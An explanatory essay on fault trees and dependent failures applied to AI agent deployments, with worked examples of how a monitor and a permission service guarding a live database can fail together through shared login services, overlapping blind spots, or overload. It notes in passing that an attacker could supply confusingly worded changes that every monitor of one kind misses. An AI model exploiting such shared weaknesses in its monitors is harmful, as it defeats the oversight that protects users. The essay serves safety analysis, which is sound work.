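# Coupled and cascading failures missing from fault-tree safety cases for AI deployments

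## Fault trees, safety cases and the parts of an AI deployment

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how an unwanted event could happen and, where data exist, how likely it is. An analyst names the event, such as the loss of all emergency power at a reactor, and works backward to the failures of individual parts that could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, and engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry later adopted it. The probability is easy to calculate if the parts fail independently, but that calculation underestimates the risk when one cause disables several parts or one failure triggers another. AI systems that take actions raise the same problem, because developers surround them with several checks that may run in the same data centre, log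 in through the same service or even use the same model.

### How a fault tree works

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the method. The analyst puts the unwanted event, called the top event, at the head of a diagram. The analyst then adds the more specific faults that lead to it, followed by the causes of those faults, and stops at basic events, the failures that the analysis does not break down further. Where to stop is partly a practical matter. If the aim is to calculate a probability, it makes sense to stop at the level for which failure data exist. Symbols called gates connect each level to the one above.

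An OR gate means any one of the inputs is enough. In the handbook's example, a hardware failure, a human error or a test can each leave a valve closed when it should be open. An AND gate means all the inputs must occur. A plant in the handbook loses all its on-site direct current only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. Backup equipment therefore appears as an AND gate, as does any set of checks that could each stop the same harm.

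Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(B | A) for the probability of B when A has happened. For a gate with inputs A and B and output Q, the rules are:

- OR gate: P(Q) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- AND gate: P(Q) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B) and the AND rule becomes plain multiplication. If B happens whenever A does, P(B | A) is 1 and the result is P(A), so the second part adds no protection. As Vesely and colleagues' remarks on the two gates show, adding the input probabilities at an OR gate and ignoring the overlap never gives too low a figure, however the inputs are related, but multiplying them at an AND gate can give one that is much too low.

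The analyst extracts from a finished tree its minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one failure were removed. If a tree reduces to T = A + B·C, where + stands for OR and · for AND, its minimal cut sets are A alone, and B together with C. A set with a single member is a single point of failure. Two analysts may draw the same logic differently and still get the same sets, which makes the list a good place to look for missing links. For example, if B and C are the breakdowns of two pumps fed by one fuse, a tree without the fuse shows a double failure, B·C. If the tree includes F, the fuse blowing, each pump stops if it breaks down or the fuse blows. Both pumps then stop under (B + F)·(C + F), which reduces to B·C + F, so the fuse is a single point of failure.

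An analyst can follow the method and still leave out the fuse. Vesely and colleagues caution that a fault tree models only the faults that its analyst finds most credible, not every way a system can fail. Where one failure changes the conditions under which another part works, they say the analyst should define the second input as B given that A has occurred, and work out its causes on that assumption. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the 1981 manual, adds a functional dependency gate for cases such as a network failure that cuts off everything connected to it. A missing coupling (any route by which the failure of one part makes the failure of another more likely) is a defect in the particular tree, not in the method, because engineers have had notation for couplings for decades.

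### Event trees, risk assessment and the safety case

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a cause to its possible outcomes. It begins with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* calls each path through the branches an accident sequence. Some sequences end in a safe recovery and others in damage to the reactor core. A separate fault tree for each responding system shows how that system could fail and gives the probability for its failure branch.

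Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the two kinds of tree to calculate how often accidents happen and how bad they are. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probabilities along a sequence, then adds up the sequences that lead to the same outcome. For US reactors, a Level 1 assessment estimates how often the core is damaged, Level 2 how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 the effects on health and land. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uncertainty grows with each level, and the result is a range of values. The NRC adds that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once.

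Deciding whether to run a system requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A number from a PRA is not enough on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its general definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, and for AI it refers to safety "within a particular training or deployment context". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) places fault trees among the analyses that support safety cases in older industries, where a regulator may approve a system based on its safety case. Engineers in those industries try to design systems so that no single failure can produce a hazard, and they look specifically for failures that would disable both a component and its backup.

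A safety case need not contain a fault tree, and few published safety cases for general-purpose AI contain one with numbers. Their prose can still assume that failures are independent. For example, the claim that a harmful action would have to get past both a filter and a reviewer has the logic of an AND gate. A reader who is reassured by it is roughly multiplying the two failure probabilities, even if nobody wrote them down. Omitting a coupling from a fault tree is a different error from leaving the independence assumption unstated, so a critic has to look for the first in the tree and the second in the prose.

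### The parts of an AI deployment

Most of the systems discussed here are AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and using it to choose the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model, a harness (which may include approval checkpoints) and a scaffold (the software that gives the model access to its tools). A tool is software that the model can call, such as a database, a browser or a code runner.

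The model usually only requests an action, and other software determines whether it runs. *Agentao* (2026) describes one such piece of software, which keeps the model's proposals separate from execution, requires the host system to authorise execution, and sends every proposal through permission checks. The actuator is the part that puts a decision into effect, such as a car's brakes or a service that writes to a live database.

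A monitor is a person, program or model that checks an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions. Human reviewers often see only a selection of these. The approval policies described in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) require a person to authorise some actions first, while sandboxes limit the files and network connections that tools can reach. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) lists other common parts, including memory, verifiers for plans and results, a safety monitor that enforces budgets and fallbacks, and telemetry, which records what happened so that people can replay it.

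Parts that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same few things in operation. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes an access-control system in which one central server checks each tool call and returns a decision. The server can do this for several agents on different machines, which keeps the rules consistent and easy to manage, but also means that one bad rule or one outage can affect every agent. During an outage, actions go through if the check is designed to fail open and are blocked if it is designed to fail closed. The server's decisions also depend on facts that come from the agent's side, including the agent's identity, role and trust level, so an error in those facts can affect the check.

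The following resources are ones that the parts of a deployment commonly share.

| Shared resource | Parts that may rely on it | How one fault could reach several parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Agent, monitor, permission checks, database | An outage stops several checks together |
| Login service | Agent, permission checks, reviewers | An account gets too much access, or reviewers cannot sign in |
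| Logs | Monitor, human reviewer | Both work from the same incomplete record |
| Base model | Agent, monitor | Both misread the same request |
| Training data | Agent, monitor built on a different model | Both models have learned the same error |
| Staff | Permission rules, monitor settings, human review | One team's misunderstanding ends up in all of them |

Diesel generators have no close equivalent to a base model or training data. McDermid and colleagues call training data the most obvious concern, since two supposedly different models that learned from the same data will probably have similar limitations. Developers can also adapt one base model both to do the work and to guard it, so a weakness in the base model may affect both versions. For the same reason, McDermid and colleagues doubt safety arguments in which an AI adviser vouches for another AI, unless the adviser is a different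 model with different training data. They argue by analogy from older engineering and give no measurements of how often such models fail together.

### Shared resources, common causes and cascades

*Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, defines failures as dependent when the probability that they all occur is not the product of their separate probabilities. This definition covers several quite different situations, in the home as well as in a reactor.

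A shared resource is something that several parts rely on. For example, a fridge and a freezer on one household circuit share a fuse, and if it blows, both warm up even though neither is faulty. The sharing is part of the layout, so an inspector can find it before anything fails.

In a common-cause failure, two or more parts fail at or near the same time from one shared cause. The blown fuse is an example, but the cause doesn't have to be something the parts rely on. Two smoke alarms installed on the same day, each with its own battery from the same pack, may both lose power in the same week. The manual uses the narrower term "common mode failure" only when the parts also fail in the same way, as the alarms do.

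A cascading failure is a sequence in which one part's failure causes the next part to fail. For example, a washing-machine hose splits, water leaks through the floor, and the light in the room below shorts out. The split hose caused the short, rather than one outside event damaging both. McDermid and colleagues give an aviation example in which an engine breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

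A single accident can involve all of these, but the terms are worth keeping apart because a safeguard against one kind of failure may not prevent another. Separate circuits would keep the freezer running when the fridge's fuse blows, but they wouldn't help with the hose. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems names maintenance and testing as one of the most likely sources of dependent failures, mainly because of poor procedures and training. It adds that engineers are less likely to catch dependent failures in software during commissioning, the checks before a system enters service. AI deployments consist largely of software, so this point is quite relevant to them.

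### The database example

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent change a live database, the one its customers are using. A monitor checks each change that the agent proposes and stops any that it flags as destructive. A separate permission service stands in front of the database and can also block a change. The unwanted event is a destructive change taking effect, for instance the deletion of every customer's orders. The starting figures are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real product:

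- The agent proposes a destructive change in 1 task in 1,000.
- The monitor misses 1 destructive change in 100.
- The permission service fails to block 1 destructive change in 100.

The tree has "a destructive change takes effect" at the top and one AND gate beneath it. Three basic events feed the gate: the agent proposes the change, the monitor misses it, and the permission service fails to block it. All three must happen, so the tree has one minimal cut set, with three members, and no single point of failure. The permission service might fail because someone wrote a wrong rule or because the service is down and fails open. The 1 in 100 covers both causes, but an analyst who wanted more detail could separate them with an OR gate under that event.

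If the three events are independent, the probability of the top event is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

or 1 in 10 million per task. A company that ran 10,000 tasks a day would expect one such change in about 1,000 days.

The same calculation is easier to picture as an event tree. In 10 million tasks the agent proposes 10,000 destructive changes. The monitor stops 9,900 of them and misses 100. The permission service blocks 99 of those 100, and one reaches the database.

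That last step assumes independence, meaning that the permission service blocks 99 in 100 of the changes the monitor missed, just as it does for destructive changes in general. But the 100 missed changes are not a random sample, since they all got past the monitor, perhaps because someone had labelled the live database as a test copy. If the permission service relies on the same label, it will let through more than one of the 100, and the true figure will be higher than 1 in 10 million.

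## How a shared cause changes the calculated probability

The figure of 1 in 10 million in the database example rests on the assumption that the three failures are independent. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), multiplication is itself the test: two failures count as independent only when the product of their separate probabilities equals the probability that both occur. For any other pair the product needs a correction:

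P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance

The covariance is the amount by which joint failures exceed what chance alone would produce. It is positive if one failure makes the other more likely, zero if the two are independent, and negative if they tend to happen on different occasions.

Each check's failure rate is not enough to calculate how often both fail together. The monitor and the permission service each fail 1 time in 100, but they might fail on all the same changes, some of them or none. The probability that both fail could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 in 100, so the result for the whole tree could be anything from 0 to 10 in a million per task. Testing each check separately, however thoroughly, cannot show where in that range a deployment falls.

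### Adding the login service to the tree

Suppose both checks use the same login service to confirm which agent is making a request. The service is down 1/1,000 of the time, and both checks fail open during an outage. Each check's 1 in 100 chance of failure still covers all other causes.

Write M for the monitor's own failure, S for the permission service's own failure and L for the login outage. Both checks fail under (M + L)·(S + L), which reduces to M·S + L, just as it did for the two pumps and their fuse. With D for the agent's proposal of a destructive change, the tree now has two minimal cut sets, D·M·S and D·L. The probability that both checks fail is

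0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

Multiplying by the 1 in 1,000 chance of a destructive proposal gives about 1.1 in a million per task, eleven times the earlier figure. In 10 million tasks, the agent proposes 10,000 destructive changes. Ten arrive during an outage, and all of them take effect. Of the other 9,990, about 100 get past the monitor and 1 of those gets past the permission service, so 11 changes reach the database. At 10,000 tasks a day, the company should expect one about every 91 days on average, compared with about every 1,000 days under the original tree. These changes would also come in clusters, because ten of every eleven would occur during outages, which total less than nine hours a year at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

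The outage is ten times rarer than either check's own failures, but it accounts for most of the risk because it disables both checks at once. Including it also changes which improvements are most useful. If the company buys a monitor that misses only 1 change in 1,000, the calculated probability in the original tree falls tenfold, to 1 in 100 million. With the login service in the tree, it falls only from 1.1 to about 1.01 in a million. Making either check fail closed during an outage would reduce it much further, to roughly 1 in 10 million, although the company would lose some legitimate work whenever the login service went down.

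Sharing a service does not always raise the risk. If the agent also needed the login service to reach the database, an outage would stop the agent along with the checks, and no destructive change could take effect. The analyst has to know what each part does when it loses the service, which a diagram of the connections alone does not show.

### The beta factor, for causes nobody drew

An analyst can add a basic event only for a cause they have thought of. The NRC procedures therefore use "common-cause failure" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not drawn in the tree. By that definition, the login outage is no longer a common-cause failure once the analyst adds it to the tree. Under the procedures, analysts should also draw cascades, then use a numerical parameter to account for the remaining dependent failures.

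The simplest of these parameters, and the earliest that analysts used in applied risk studies, is the beta factor, written β. It is the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If Q is a part's total failure probability, the part fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q and together with its partners with probability βQ. For two parts,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

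With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.001081, so the probability in the database example is about 1.08 in a million. This is close to the redrawn tree's 1.1 in a million because both calculations use a probability of 1 in 1,000 for the shared failures. The results differ slightly because the beta factor counts the shared failures as part of the original 1 in 100, while the redrawn tree added the outage on top of it.

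| Beta factor | Destructive changes per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10 |

A beta factor of 0.1 raises the calculated probability almost elevenfold, even though nine out of ten of a part's failures leave its partner working. Even a beta factor of 0.01 doubles it. An analyst who leaves out the parameter is in effect setting it to zero, as in the top row.

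Because β is a ratio, an analyst can estimate it from failure records without knowing how many times the equipment worked correctly, which operators seldom count. According to the NRC procedures, estimates of β do not appear to vary much between widely different types of component. An analyst can see from the redrawn tree that the login service is the shared cause, but cannot learn from β = 0.1 what the cause is or how to remove it.

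Analysts often need both remedies and must then avoid counting a cause twice. In the example, β should exclude login outages once the tree includes them. If other, unidentified causes accounted for 5% of each check's remaining failures, the combined result would be about 1.6 in a million.

### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model becomes crude as the number of parts grows, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. Suppose the company adds a third check that also fails 1 time in 100. With β = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, which is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000, so the third check makes almost no difference. This result may be too pessimistic, since some causes will disable two checks and spare the third. According to the NRC procedures, common-cause events recorded at nuclear plants did not always disable every redundant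 component. The beta factor gives reasonable, slightly pessimistic answers for up to three or four components, and is generally too pessimistic beyond that.

The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a parameter for each further part. Beta becomes the probability that the cause of one part's failure also disables at least one other. Gamma (γ) is the probability that a cause which has disabled two parts disables at least a third, delta (δ) does the same for a fourth, and so on. In a group of three similar parts, the probabilities are:

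- one particular part alone: (1 − β)Q
- one particular pair and no other: ½β(1 − γ)Q
- all three from one cause: βγQ

The half appears because each part belongs to two possible pairs. If β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, half the causes that disable two checks also disable the third, and the probability that one cause disables all three is 0.0005. Adding the rarer combinations, such as a shared cause for two checks and a separate fault in the third, gives about 0.00051. The database figure becomes about 0.5 in a million, so the third check has halved the risk. Plain multiplication would have given 1 in a billion, roughly 500 times lower.

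The alpha-factor model describes much the same thing in a form that is easier to estimate. Its parameters are based on failure events in the whole group, whereas the Greek letters are based on failures of individual parts. The factor αₖ is the fraction of events in which exactly k parts fail, so the alphas for a group add up to 1. If a pair of pumps has 100 recorded events, 95 in which one pump fails and 5 in which both do, then α₁ is 0.95 and α₂ is 0.05. Those events include 105 individual pump failures (95 plus twice 5), of which 10 were shared, so the beta factor is 10/105, or about 0.095.

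The testing schedule also affects the calculated probability. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) gives separate formulas for components tested together and components tested in turn. For the imaginary pumps, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is about 0.095Q if they are tested together and 0.05Q if they are tested in turn. An analyst who borrows an alpha factor therefore needs to know how the data behind it were collected. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model in its own risk models of operating US reactors.

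None of the three models accounts for the particular layout of a system. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, list this among the models' limitations, along with the assumption that every cause can spread to every part in a group. They propose separate alphas for each route by which a cause can spread, such as a shared maintenance team, installation procedure or location, and count a route only where the parts share it. Their worked example has two generators and three pumps, with assumed failure probabilities. The generators share all three routes. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, and pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure.

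The system in that example fails with a probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, whereas treating all the failures as independent would give about 0.5 in 10,000. Nearly three quarters of the higher figure comes from the loss of both generators to a shared cause, although only 2% of generator failures are of that kind. The arithmetic of the login outage therefore applies to any pair of parts that a system relies on heavily, not just to software.

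### Inputs that are hard for every version

Drawing the shared cause in the fault tree works well for an outage, but it is less clear what to draw when two monitors are running normally and both misjudge the same request.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to protect systems against bugs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that identical copies of a program don't help because every copy contains the same faults. Engineers instead had separate teams write versions from one specification, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much protection that can give.

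They treat each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might have written. Every input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a version drawn in this way fails on x. Because the teams work separately, two versions fail independently on any one given input, and the probability that both fail on it is θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. The overall probability is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

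P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two versions' average failure probabilities gives the squared mean. The probability that both fail is that square plus the variance, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs and can never be negative. Two versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think equal difficulty is unlikely in most applications.

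Programs written by teams who never speak to each other can still have linked failures. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two similar coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6, and the two sets of conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25. A tail on one coin is evidence that the conditions favour tails, although neither coin influences the other. In the same way, when one version of a program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

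With monitors the gap can be much wider. Suppose that 1% of destructive changes are worded so confusingly that any monitor of a certain kind misses them 90% of the time, and that such a monitor misses the rest only 0.1% of the time. For 100,000 changes the expected numbers are:

| | Confusing changes | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| One monitor misses | 900 | 99 | 999 |
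| Two monitors both miss | 810 | about 0.1 | about 810 |

Each monitor misses about 1% of the changes. Two monitors both miss about 0.8%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent, because the second catches only about 19% of what the first misses. Three monitors would all miss about 0.73%, and ten would all miss about 0.35%. If the company in the database example added a second monitor of this kind, and the permission service still failed independently, the risk would fall by about a fifth, whereas multiplying the individual probabilities would give a fall of 99%.

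A low average miss rate is therefore no evidence that the monitors fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee point out. If the monitors had missed every kind of change 1% of the time, their average would have been the same, but their failures would have been independent.

Hardware engineers use a similar model, the binomial failure rate model, which is described in the NRC procedures. In this model, a shock reaches every component in a group, and each component then fails independently with a fixed probability. The confusing changes are like shocks with a failure probability of 0.9. The original version tended to underestimate how often many components failed at once, so its users added "lethal" shocks, which disable every component in the group. The equivalent for monitors would be a change that no monitor of that kind can recognise, so adding more copies would not help.

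Eckhardt and Lee concentrate on redundant systems that take a majority vote instead of letting any one part block an action. In one illustration with invented figures, versions fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure probability below 1 in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Adding versions can also make failure more likely. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on it. This does not happen in the database example, where either check can stop a change by itself.

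### Deliberately different designs

Since the trouble comes from inputs that are hard for every version, an obvious response is to build versions that find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Method A then has one difficulty function and method B another:

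P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the two methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance of θ and the formula is Eckhardt and Lee's. If they differ, the covariance is usually smaller. It can even be negative, in which case versions built by different methods would, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

To see how much overlap matters, we can vary only the share of confusing changes that the two monitors have in common. Each monitor is still confused by 1% of changes, and it misses 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest.

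| Share of confusing changes in common | Both monitors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81% | 81 times as often |
| Half | 0.41% | 41 times as often |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | the same |
| None | 0.002% | about one fifth as often |

The third row shows what would happen if each monitor's weak spots were scattered at random. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes an overlap about as small as the one in that row. Halving the overlap is worthwhile, but it still leaves the joint miss rate at 41 times the product of the two rates.

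Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation, as in the bottom row, in a real application. They expect the covariance to be positive usually, because some parts of a problem are hard whatever the approach. They extend this doubt to systems whose channels work on different physical principles. Different sensors are unlikely to break in the same way, but the people who design the processing behind them may still make mistakes about the same situations. Similarly, a language-model monitor and a rule-based permission service have very little in common technically, but both may allow a deletion if someone has labelled the live database as a test copy.

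They think different methods are better than similar ones, other things being equal. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that where the covariance is not negative, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. But other things are often unequal. A manager who pairs the best available method with a very different but weaker one may end up with a less reliable system than if both teams had used the best. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be replacing a second copy of a strong monitor with an unrelated weak one. This helps only if the weak monitor catches enough of what the strong one misses, which the developer can't determine from the weak monitor's overall miss rate.

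Both software models also describe versions that never change. Developers fix monitors when they find errors. If they correct two monitors using the same list of failures, the errors left in the two may well overlap more than before.

### Where the parameters come from

The formulas are simple enough. Finding numbers to put in them is the hard part, and AI deployments are badly placed for it.

For software, Littlewood and colleagues warn that an engineer can rarely estimate difficulty, because doing so would take many independently written versions of one program. The theoretical results are also averages over all the versions that teams might have produced, and a particular pair can be much better or worse, so the engineer has to measure how often that pair fails on the same inputs. AI developers may have an advantage, since they can run a dozen monitors on the same thousand test cases in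 an afternoon, and several research groups have measured the overlap of AI errors this way. The measured overlap applies to the mix of inputs in the test set, but an attacker looking for confusing changes will supply many more hard cases.

For hardware, analysts take beta and alpha factors from records of past failures. The nuclear industry has worked on this for decades. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of US nuclear plant events that goes back to 1980. Two analysts check each event's classification, then a risk analyst and later outside experts review the results, but the classification still depends partly on judgement. The numbers also go out of date. Common-cause events became much less frequent between 1980 and 1997, and the later estimates leave out the earlier years.

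A common-cause parameter estimated from past failures covers only the kinds of coupling that have already occurred in similar equipment. O'Connor and Mosleh describe the premise as a transferable ratio, meaning that the analyst applies an average from many plants to one. This is reasonable for diesel generators because there are many of them, built and maintained in much the same way. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has acknowledged that uncertainties in its modelling could in some cases lead it to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

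AI systems do not appear to have a comparable record, and it isn't obvious what would count as "similar equipment". A developer may replace the model behind a monitor several times a year, and a beta factor measured on the old model may not apply to the new one. Analysts also normally apply these parameters to groups of like components, such as two pumps of the same design. A monitor and a permission service would not form such a group, so an analyst who followed the usual practice might give them no beta factor and just multiply their failure probabilities.

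To estimate the beta factor from its own data, a company would need to log every destructive change that one check missed and the other stopped, as well as those that got past both. If it investigates only the deletions that customers notice, every failure in its records will be a double failure and the estimate will be 1. Even with good logs, the data would accumulate slowly. At 10,000 tasks a day and the rates in the example, the monitor would miss about 37 destructive changes a year, and with β = 0.1 only about four of those would involve a shared cause. Testing the checks with planted destructive changes would produce data faster, but only on couplings that are active during the test. If the login service stays up throughout, the company won't learn what happens when it goes down.

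## How failures spread through load and feedback

A beta factor, or a basic event for the login service, accounts for a cause that hits several parts at once. Failures can also spread over time. When one part stops, its work moves to the others, and the extra load may stop them too. An ordinary, or static, fault tree has trouble modeling this because such trees "lack an internal state" (*One Net Fits All*, 2018). The result depends only on which basic events have occurred, not on when or in what order.

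The order of events is the least worrying omission. Suppose a company keeps a backup monitor and a switch that turns it on when the main monitor stops. If the switch breaks before the main monitor stops, nothing starts the backup and monitoring is lost. In the reverse order, the backup is already running when the switch breaks, so monitoring continues. An AND gate counts both orders as a loss of monitoring. If they are equally likely, the gate overstates the risk about twofold, which errs on the safe side.

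When a part fails and its load moves to the surviving parts, a fault tree tends to underestimate the chance of further failures. Basic events normally have fixed probabilities, but a monitor that has just taken over its partner's work may be much more likely to fail than it was a minute earlier. An analyst can write this as P(B | A), the probability that monitor B fails given that its partner A has failed, but must first work out how much work B will receive and how B will handle it.

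Feedback is even harder to represent in a fault tree. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) defines a fault tree as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of one-way links that never lead back to their starting point. A loop in which overload causes time-outs and time-outs cause more overload doesn't fit that definition.

Repairs can also depend on the broken part. An analyst usually uses a part's normal repair time to work out how often it is unavailable. But if the engineers who would repair the login service need it to sign in, the repair will take much longer than normal.

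### Three copies of a monitor

Suppose that the company in the database example runs three copies of its monitor. Each copy can handle 40 checks a second, 70 checks arrive each second, and any two copies are enough. Each copy is out of action 1/1,000 of the time. In the fault tree, the company loses monitoring when at least two copies are out together:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million.

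As is common in software, the program that sends the checks waits two seconds for an answer, then sends the check once more. When a copy fails, the other two need three seconds to take over its connections and answer nothing in that time, so at least 210 checks pile up. The two copies clear 80 a second, so a new check at the back of the queue waits about 2.6 seconds. The program stops waiting after two and sends it again. Soon it is sending every check twice, so 140 arrive each second against a capacity of 80. The queue keeps growing, and both copies work at full capacity on checks the program is no longer waiting for.

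Any single failure is now enough to lose monitoring, and the probability is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.003

or about 3 in 1,000, a thousand times the earlier figure. Repairing the failed copy doesn't end the overload either, because three copies can handle only 120 checks a second and 140 are still arriving. Someone has to reduce the load or clear the queues.

The loss of one copy could not have caused this by itself. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a system cannot get stuck like this unless the triggering events together use up all its spare capacity. Here the spare capacity is 50 checks a second, of which the failed copy removes only 40, and the three-second pause uses up the rest. An analyst could easily leave the pause out of a fault tree, because a short delay during a takeover is not a failure of any part.

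How much this matters depends on the rest of the deployment. If the monitor fails open, its overall failure rate in the database example rises modestly, from 1 in 100 to about 1.3 in 100, because its own mistakes still cause most of the failures. But if the permission service also fails open and its requests wait in the same queue, both checks fail together, and the risk of a destructive change rises from 0.1 to about 3.1 in a million per task.

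### Metastable failures

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) defines a metastable failure as one that occurs in a system that cannot control how much load it receives. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, which persists after the trigger has gone. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) quotes this definition. The 2021 paper by Bronson and colleagues treats the feedback loop that sustains the bad state as the root cause, rather than the trigger, because many different triggers can lead to the same state.

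Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees about the root cause but thinks the paper overstates its novelty, because control engineers, among others, already knew such failures well. He also explains that a sensible team can make these failures more likely by adding retries. The team sees its daily error rate fall and may not notice that retries can also turn a small outage into a long one.

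Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for cases where a temporary trigger was followed by something that multiplied the work or reduced capacity, and kept performance low after the trigger had gone. They also looked for typical remedies, such as turning requests away. Twenty-one incidents qualified, four each at AWS, Google and Microsoft and nine elsewhere, though some are only plausible cases because the public reports lacked detail. The team also studied a 22nd incident, at Twitter, from inside the company.

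About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, or unnoticed bugs. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than half of them.

The Twitter incident shows that a feedback loop can form without retries. During a load test on a busy day, requests queued up and filled the computers' memory. The software then spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, so the queue grew. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below a level the service had handled well earlier, but the success rate kept falling and stayed below target until they restarted the service.

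The survey gives good evidence that these failures happen at many companies, and it includes at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. An analyst can't estimate a probability from it, because companies seldom publish reports on small incidents and nobody counted the overloads that ended by themselves. Huang and colleagues call metastable failures "relatively infrequent".

### The AWS outage of October 2025

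AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in northern Virginia that involved the order of events, load, feedback and blocked repairs. Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database service, and look up its network addresses in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Three programs called Enactors, which AWS describes as fully independent, ran in separate groups of data centres and kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date.

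On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but by the time it applied the plan, a second Enactor had applied a newer one, which it overwrote. The second Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left all the Enactors unable to apply further updates. A fault tree with three Enactor breakdowns under an AND gate would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, and would have left out this failure, in which neither Enactor broke down.

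Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the outage began, but problems continued in EC2, AWS's rented computers. The program that manages EC2's physical servers needs a current lease on each server before it can start anything new there. Many leases had expired during the outage. The program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the program on selected machines. It had renewed every lease by 5:28 AM, three hours after the DNS failure that triggered the collapse had ended.

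The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers. An automatic health checker tested some of those servers before their settings had arrived, marked healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then restored it when a later check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health checker, and its delays caused other automatic systems to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic removal. A monitor that can disconnect equipment can therefore be part of a feedback loop.

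Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, had an automatic repair that replaced a cluster's servers when their credentials expired. The replacements had to come from EC2, which could not start new servers, so the repair left clusters unavailable. AWS restored the last of them more than 25 hours after it restored the DNS records. AWS's customer support site also failed. It was designed to bypass an account-data service if that service failed to respond properly, but the service returned invalid answers, and the site accepted them and locked out legitimate users. Choosing whether a check fails open or closed does not help when the check keeps running and returns wrong answers.

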